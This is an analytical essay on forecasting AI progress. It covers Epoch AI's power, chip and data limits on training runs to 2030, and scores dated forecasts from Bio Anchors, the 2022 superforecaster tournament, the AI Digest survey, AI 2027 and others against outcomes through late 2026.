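In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. One constraint was power. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute as the run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

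| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

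Latency is the unavoidable delay as data pass through a model and between chips. Larger models need more steps in sequence, so beyond some size a run cannot finish in time no matter how many chips it uses.

The size of a training run is limited by the tightest constraint, since the run has to satisfy all of them. Epoch sampled the uncertain inputs at random many times and linked some of them. For example, chip production and power supply tended to grow together, because investors who pay for one will probably pay for the other. Combining all the constraints, Epoch estimated that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, with power probably the tightest constraint and chips the next tightest.

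Growth of 4× a year, Epoch's estimate of the trend at the time, would lead to exactly that level, so the study gave no reason to lower the forecast. It does give a reason if growth is 5× a year. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the faster trend passes the central estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ in spring 2029 and reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ by the end of 2030, which is above the top of the power range. To stay within the central estimate until then, growth would have to average about 3× a year.

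However, the actual limit could be higher, because Epoch assumed that nobody would expand the power supply beyond what utilities and analysts were forecasting, and it left out synthetic data, which AI models generate. The limit could also be lower, because Epoch assumed that a company could put 80 percent of its computing capacity into training when a large run began. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later estimated that training takes only about a third of AI power, with experiments and serving users taking the rest. If the leading company could spare only a third, the power limit would be less than half as high.

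Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* still concludes that exponential growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely continue to 2030. It lists chip or energy shortages and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for a departure from this trend, along with automated research, which could speed growth up.

### Cost limits and the 2018 compute trend

The best-known cost limit comes from *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The report applied cloud-computing prices to the compute trend that OpenAI had reported in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months. A model on the trend line would have cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026. Even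 if the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027.

Lohn and Musser also counted chips, and calculated that by December 2025 a single model on the trend line would need every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. An error of a factor of ten in the count would move that date by only a year. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

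They were right that training compute could not keep growing 11.5× a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025, roughly 900 times what Grok 4 used. But they also expected progress to depend more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute, and training compute has kept growing 5× a year. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a later brief, interpreted the slowdown from the pace of the 2010s as a sign of weakening demand for the largest models. The cost calculation showed that growth of 11.5× a year was impossible, but it could not show whether growth would slow to 5× or 1.5×.

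### Forecasts of running out of text

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026, lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the date for high-quality text to between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. The later paper gives the earlier prediction as 2024, although the original announcement said only that it would happen before 2026.

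The revision came mainly from a larger estimate of the stock. The 2022 estimate was about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which made the estimate about five times larger. Others showed that developers could train on the same text several times with little harm to performance, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

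For the new estimate, Villalobos and colleagues started from about 250 billion web pages, each with 7,000 bytes of text, and counted roughly four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the total at 510 trillion tokens. They judged 10 to 40 percent of this usable and, after allowing for repeated training, estimated an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens.

Datasets had been growing 2.4× a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase in the stock postpones exhaustion by:

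log 30 ÷ log 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years

This is almost exactly the shift from 2024 to 2028. When a trend is fast, an error in the bound moves the date of the limit fairly little, which is why Lohn and Musser could be so far off on chips without changing their date much. Slower growth makes the date less reliable. A tenfold error in the bound moves it by one year at 11.5× annual growth, 1.4 years at 5× and 2.6 years at 2.4×.

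The date also depends on how developers use the text. Many train smaller models on more data than would be best for a given amount of compute, because small models are cheaper to run. If they use five times the usual ratio of data to model size, the text runs out in 2027, and at 100 times it would have run out in 2025.

The original deadline has passed without a visible slowdown in training compute, and capabilities have improved faster since 2024. Either good text has not run out or developers have found enough to replace it. Both possibilities count against using that deadline to lower a forecast of AI progress. The 2028 date is still untested. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that natural text will run out at about the time that compute growth becomes three to four times slower, after 2027 to 2029. If that slowdown is measured on a logarithmic scale, a trend of 5× a year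 would fall to between 1.5× and 1.7× a year.

### The limits checked against late 2026

Predictions about hardware supply have a mixed record. In 2024, Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and chips to get 44 percent faster each year, which together imply that computing power would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The actual rate since 2024, 2.5×, is within that range. Google's chip supplier Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

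Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that projects would take longer to build as they grew, and gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion data centre. Construction has gone faster than that, and Epoch's current estimate is January 2028. This example therefore no longer supports a four- or five-year wait, though larger projects may still take longer than small ones.

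| Predicted limit | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the 11.5× trend (Lohn and Musser) | Break by 2024 or 2025 | Correct, but growth continued at 5× |
| High-quality text (Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) | Before 2026 | Revised to 2028, no visible slowdown |
| Hyperion's construction time (Epoch AI) | Late 2029 or 2030 | Expected by January 2028 |
| Training time (Epoch AI) | May 2027 | Open |
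| Power and chips (Epoch AI) | 2030 | Open, chip growth within the predicted range |

Only the cost limit has clearly held, and it applied to the steepest trend. It is too early to test the two limits most relevant to current forecasts.

### Deadlines and substitutes

Electricity supply is hard to expand at short notice. Epoch AI reports that in the United States a transmission line typically takes about ten years to complete, new power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Spending more today therefore adds little to the supply in 2027, but it can add much more by 2030, since developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years. Epoch estimates that power infrastructure would add only about 40 percent to the cost of the chips, so a company that could afford the chips could probably afford the power.

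Data shortages give developers an immediate reason to look for substitutes. They can train on images and video, generate synthetic data, or make models larger without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that making models larger in this way could deliver the equivalent of up to two further orders of magnitude of compute before gains level off. Synthetic data work best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch roughly estimates that generating them might double the compute a model requires. At 5× growth a year, that would delay scaling by about five months rather than stop it.

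### When an adjustment deserves trust

A forecaster has a good case for adjusting a trend forecast after identifying the factor that will stop growing, estimating its limit and when the trend will reach it, and checking whether workarounds are large and fast enough to replace the lost growth. The general claim that nothing grows forever doesn't justify an adjustment because it includes none of this information.

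Lohn and Musser specified a limiting factor, its bound and a date for the break in the trend, but their calculation gave no growth rate for the years after the break. The 2022 data forecast also included all three, but it failed as a guide to AI progress because it assumed no major gains in data efficiency, an assumption the paper called unrealistic.

The training-time limit is more useful because it also implies a growth rate for the years after it is reached. Developers might still make up the lost growth with more chips for a while, so a forecaster need not apply the whole adjustment. A forecaster who gives this a 50% chance can take the geometric mean of the fully adjusted rate, 3.6×, and the unadjusted rate, 5×, which gives growth of 4.2× a year after May 2027.

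Forecasters should record the reason for the change along with the number. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69 percent of surveyed companies claimed to record why they adjusted forecasts, but none of the four companies observed did so effectively, so staff had little chance to learn from their mistakes. With a dated reason, a forecaster can check in mid-2027 whether training runs have stopped getting longer, and remove the adjustment if they haven't.

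## How AI forecasters' predictions have scored since 2019

Since 2019, several groups of forecasters have published dated predictions about AI, often with their reasons. Scoring these predictions avoids hindsight, the main weakness of testing a forecasting rule on past data.

Hardly any of these forecasters named one of the three rules, so the labels here are based on their stated reasoning. A forecast counts as damped if the forecaster expected growth to slow, even if they gave no formula. A fourth label, accelerating, covers forecasts in which growth keeps speeding up. Some labels are guesses, because the forecasters gave mixed reasons or none.

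### The growth assumptions in Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a report known as Bio Anchors. It estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute such a model would need with 2020 algorithms, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. She then projected effective compute:

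effective compute = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's model includes algorithmic efficiency because halving the compute an algorithm needs for a given result has the same effect as doubling the available compute. The model gave a 46 percent chance that the required compute would be affordable by 2050, and Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's growth assumptions with ones inferred from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The table converts the doubling and halving times into yearly growth.

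| Input, from about 2025 | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× | 1.5× |
| Effective compute | 2.1× to 2.5× | 2.0× |

Cotra's spending path was effectively a damped trend. She expected a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and a $1 billion run by 2025, or growth of about 2.2× a year. After that, she expected spending to double about every two years, then grow more slowly until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output, and from then on to grow with that economy at 3 percent a year.

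For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, and found that the compute required had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7× a year. Cotra slowed this to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Her adjustment lowers the slope once instead of letting it fade, so it is closer to the Theta method than to damping with φ. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of her forecasting model, and that some readers would reasonably adjust it the other way.

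### Why Bio Anchors looks too slow

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error in Cotra's forecast to its assumption about algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the assumptions in Cotra's model and in Tom Davidson's update of it with later figures from Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year. Epoch's figures give 10.7×, combining 3.6× from more compute with 3× from better algorithms. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives a median date of 2030 instead of 2043.

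The decision to slow the measured rate explains about a quarter of this gap on a logarithmic scale. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast assumed algorithmic improvement of about 1.3× a year, instead of the 1.7× that Hernandez and Brown measured. About half of the gap arises because 1.7× was itself far below 3×, and the last quarter comes from underestimating growth in physical compute. A straight line through the only data Cotra used would therefore also have been much too low. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to algorithms improving much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the simple gains.

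There are several reasons to doubt this diagnosis:

- The 3.6× figure seems to describe only the years before 2025. Cotra's inputs for that period multiply to about 3.8× a year, but her later ones give only 2.1× to 2.5×. The comparison therefore understates how slow her long-run forecast was.
- The 10.7× figure is an estimate, not a recorded outcome. Epoch's range for algorithmic progress goes up to 6× a year, and its measured growth in training compute since 2020 is 5×, not 3.6×.
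- The corrected date of 2030 hasn't been tested. Astral Codex Ten says that it matches current opinion, but its author, Scott Alexander, also co-wrote a forecast of very early AI.
- The compute requirement may matter more than growth. Hadshar notes that with a low enough requirement, even the superforecasters' slow inputs are consistent with very early dates. Alexander replies that Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out, but allows that this may have been luck.

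The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that a new paradigm would make Cotra's calculation obsolete. Alexander thinks none has, and that the 2024 speed-up was too small to count. But reasoning models improved partly by using more compute when answering, which Cotra's formula leaves out. Counting that improvement as algorithmic progress after the fact would let almost any surprise fit her formula.

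Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, criticised Cotra's model for using single numbers instead of ranges for key growth inputs, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. A damped forecast with a wide range could have allowed for the same error.

### The 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament

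Superforecasters predicted AI benchmark scores badly even one year ahead. In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest with them on the forecasting platform Hypermind. According to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's blog, they expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from about 7 percent to 13 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50 percent. They expected the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, to rise from 44 to 57 percent, but it rose to 68 percent.

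MATH and MMLU were both new benchmarks, so forecasters had hardly any trend to damp or extend. The MATH paper reported that scores were rising very slowly with model size, which may have encouraged low forecasts. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, but his 2022 predictions for the following year were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th.

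The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four AI tests. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last row is for a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

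| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The clearest case of damping in the tournament was training cost. Superforecasters predicted that the most expensive run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that figure in 2023. Hadshar reports that forecasters who gave low figures started from recent costs of around $10 million and applied a modest multiplier. Some, she reports, argued that growth could not last many more years. For 2030, both groups predicted only $100 million to $180 million.

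The tournament's median forecast for algorithmic progress was lower than an extrapolation of past growth, so forecasters at or below the median assumed that growth would slow. The benchmark forecasts are harder to interpret because pessimism about AI and damping of a trend would look the same in the published probabilities.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts in the field expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. They also overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air by a factor of at least 30. The superforecasters predicted slower progress than the experts in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for climate technology.

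Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a forecast of no change or a simple extrapolation of the trend. The group median did better than individuals but still didn't beat the extrapolation. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so this result is little evidence about how to forecast fast AI growth.

The tournament's long-range AI forecasts have not yet resolved. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives median dates of 2060 from superforecasters and 2046 from experts for an advanced AI system that passes four specified tests. Forecasters who argued for later dates cited unsustainable trends, a shortage of training data and diminishing returns.

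### 421 forecasts for the end of 2025

Forecasters did much better in the 2025 AI Digest survey. Around the start of the year, 421 people forecast benchmark scores and company revenue for December. The table uses Epoch AI's published results, including its later correction for OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research problems on which a human expert's result scores 1, and Cybench is a set of cybersecurity challenges.

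| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast growth as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 207% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 66% |

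The last column measures growth in log-odds for percentage scores, in points for RE-Bench, and in logarithms for revenue. Log-odds turn a logistic curve into a straight line. The forecasters expected half the actual growth on Cybench and twice the actual growth on SWE-bench Verified. Across the five benchmarks, the geometric mean of predicted growth to actual growth is 93 percent, so the survey shows hardly any overall bias toward predicting slow progress on benchmarks.

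The few dozen written explanations suggest that forecasters used different rules for different questions. On Cybench, some expected the test to be hard and didn't extrapolate the trend. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores because those scores would reveal dangerous hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters pointed to developers' efforts to improve their scores and expected scores to rise quickly through the steep part of an S-curve.

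Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep growing two- to threefold a year, but the survey's starting value was out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic together were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Threefold growth from that base would have given $19 billion, but actual growth was 4.8-fold. Old data and faster growth both contributed to the miss, so it is weak evidence about damping.

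These forecasters weren't typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected AI to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this sooner gave higher benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate than the rest.

### AI 2027's accelerating curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the only well-known forecast that clearly assumed acceleration. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their median dates were later.

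In the accelerating version of its time-horizon forecast, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the previous one, then infinitely many doublings fit into:

D ÷ (1 − r) months

With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months if r is 0.9 and after 80 months if r is 0.95.

Small differences in r are hard to see early on. At an r of 0.9, the first three doublings take 10.8 months, compared with 12 months under steady doubling. Critics objected that many curves fit the past data and that the conceptual case for acceleration was weak. They also found errors in the model. Fixing these and making other changes they had suggested moved one author's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

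The authors have since acknowledged further problems with the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They write that nobody knows which time horizon would mean that AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. They add that people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, which leads to vastly different predictions.

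Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what happened in 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026. The details varied widely:

- SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5 percent by mid-2025, when the scenario had it at 85.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
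- The 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path in the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path the authors had published, which contained a graphing error.

Damping would have improved the overall forecast, since actual progress was slower than in the scenario. But the grade depends on how the authors average their predictions. The February figure rises from about 65 to 75 percent if each prediction, rather than each category, gets equal weight.

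The authors' later updates moved toward faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. The authors had graded that speedup as behind schedule in February.

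### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months.

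The largest misses were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts on the same panel. The best score reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

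Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between it and the slower one. He also treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain, although a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes about as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

Even on the better-suited log-odds scale, continuing the 2025 growth from 40.7 percent gives a FrontierMath score of 55 percent by September 2026, far below the actual 94 percent. Progress on this test sped up, so both straight-line and damped forecasts would have been too low.

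Most panel members expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours still looked about right in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Todd forecast $225 billion for frontier AI companies, which may prove too high.

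### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50 percent time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The record then was about five hours. Cotra mostly extrapolated the long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year, which would bring the record to a little under 20 hours, and raised the result to 24 because growth might recently have sped up.

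Within weeks of the January forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. It solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least one attempt. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

So far the original forecast looks too low and the replacement too high. In its November update, METR puts recent models at about 40 hours, a working week, which is the top of Cotra's January range, although the update uses newer and longer tasks. Extrapolating the post-2024 trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, with a doubling every four months, would have given a forecast of 40 hours for November 2026. Damping that trend with a φ of 0.8 gives 26 hours.

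### How much independent evidence the record contains

Most of these forecasts were too low, but they are far from independent. Nearly all of those made since late 2024 cover the same boom, and a few models settled many of the questions. If n forecast errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about a common bias as this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

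Twenty questions whose results have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent questions. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four AI results would happen, if the results were independent. If the results all depended on one cause, the chance could be as high as 1 in 43, which is the chance the superforecasters gave to the Olympiad gold alone.

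Whether AI forecasts look too aggressive or too cautious can depend on which ones are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public claims about AI. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, four had failed because they predicted too much too soon, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd mostly scored numerical forecasts from panels, and those tended to be too cautious.

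Scoring forecasts before their deadline also favours the conclusion that people underestimated the pace of progress. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in July, if the actual figure has already passed it, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Todd's revenue forecast is still unsettled for this reason.

Developers can also tune models to popular benchmarks, so benchmark forecasts that proved too low are weaker evidence against damping AI trends in general. However, developers worked hard on SWE-bench Verified, and its score still came in below the forecasts. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is harder to inflate by training for a test.

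Many of the misses can't be used to judge damping, because an undamped forecast from the same information would usually have been too low as well. Cotra's algorithmic forecast relied on one slow series, the Hypermind contestants had almost no trend to use, and the revenue forecasters had old data.

The table lists the main forecasts. Errors are actual minus forecast, so a positive number means the forecast was too low. A question mark means the label is uncertain.

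| Forecast | Date | Rule | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors: effective compute grows 3.6× a year | 2020 | Damped | 10.7× (estimate) | +0.5 OOM a year |
| Hypermind: 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 2021 | Damped? | 50% | +37 points |
| Hypermind: 57% on MMLU by June 2022 | 2021 | Damped? | 68% | +11 points |
| Tournament superforecasters: $35 million training run by end of 2024 | 2022 | Damped | Exceeded in 2023 | Too low, final size unknown |
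| Tournament superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Damped? | Happened | +98 points of probability |
| AI Digest: 1.1 on RE-Bench by end of 2025 | Early 2025 | Straight-line? | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| AI Digest: 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | Early 2025 | Straight-line? | 40.7% | +1 point |
| AI Digest: 60% on OSWorld by end of 2025 | Early 2025 | Straight-line? | 72.6% | +13 points |
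| AI Digest: 62% on Cybench by end of 2025 | Early 2025 | Damped? | 82% | +20 points |
| AI Digest: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by end of 2025 | Early 2025 | Accelerating? | 80.9% | −7 points |
| AI Digest: $16 billion revenue by end of 2025 | Early 2025 | Straight-line, from old data | $30.4 billion | +0.3 OOM |
| AI 2027: overall pace of progress | April 2025 | Accelerating | 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace | −25% to −35% |
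| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by end of 2026 | August 2025 | Between straight-line and breakpoint-aware? | 94% by September 2026 | +62 points so far |
| Cotra: 24-hour time horizon by end of 2026 | January 2026 | Straight-line, raised slightly | About 40 hours in November | +0.2 OOM so far |
| Cotra: over 100 hours by end of 2026 | February 2026 | Breakpoint-aware? | About 40 hours in November | At least −0.4 OOM so far |
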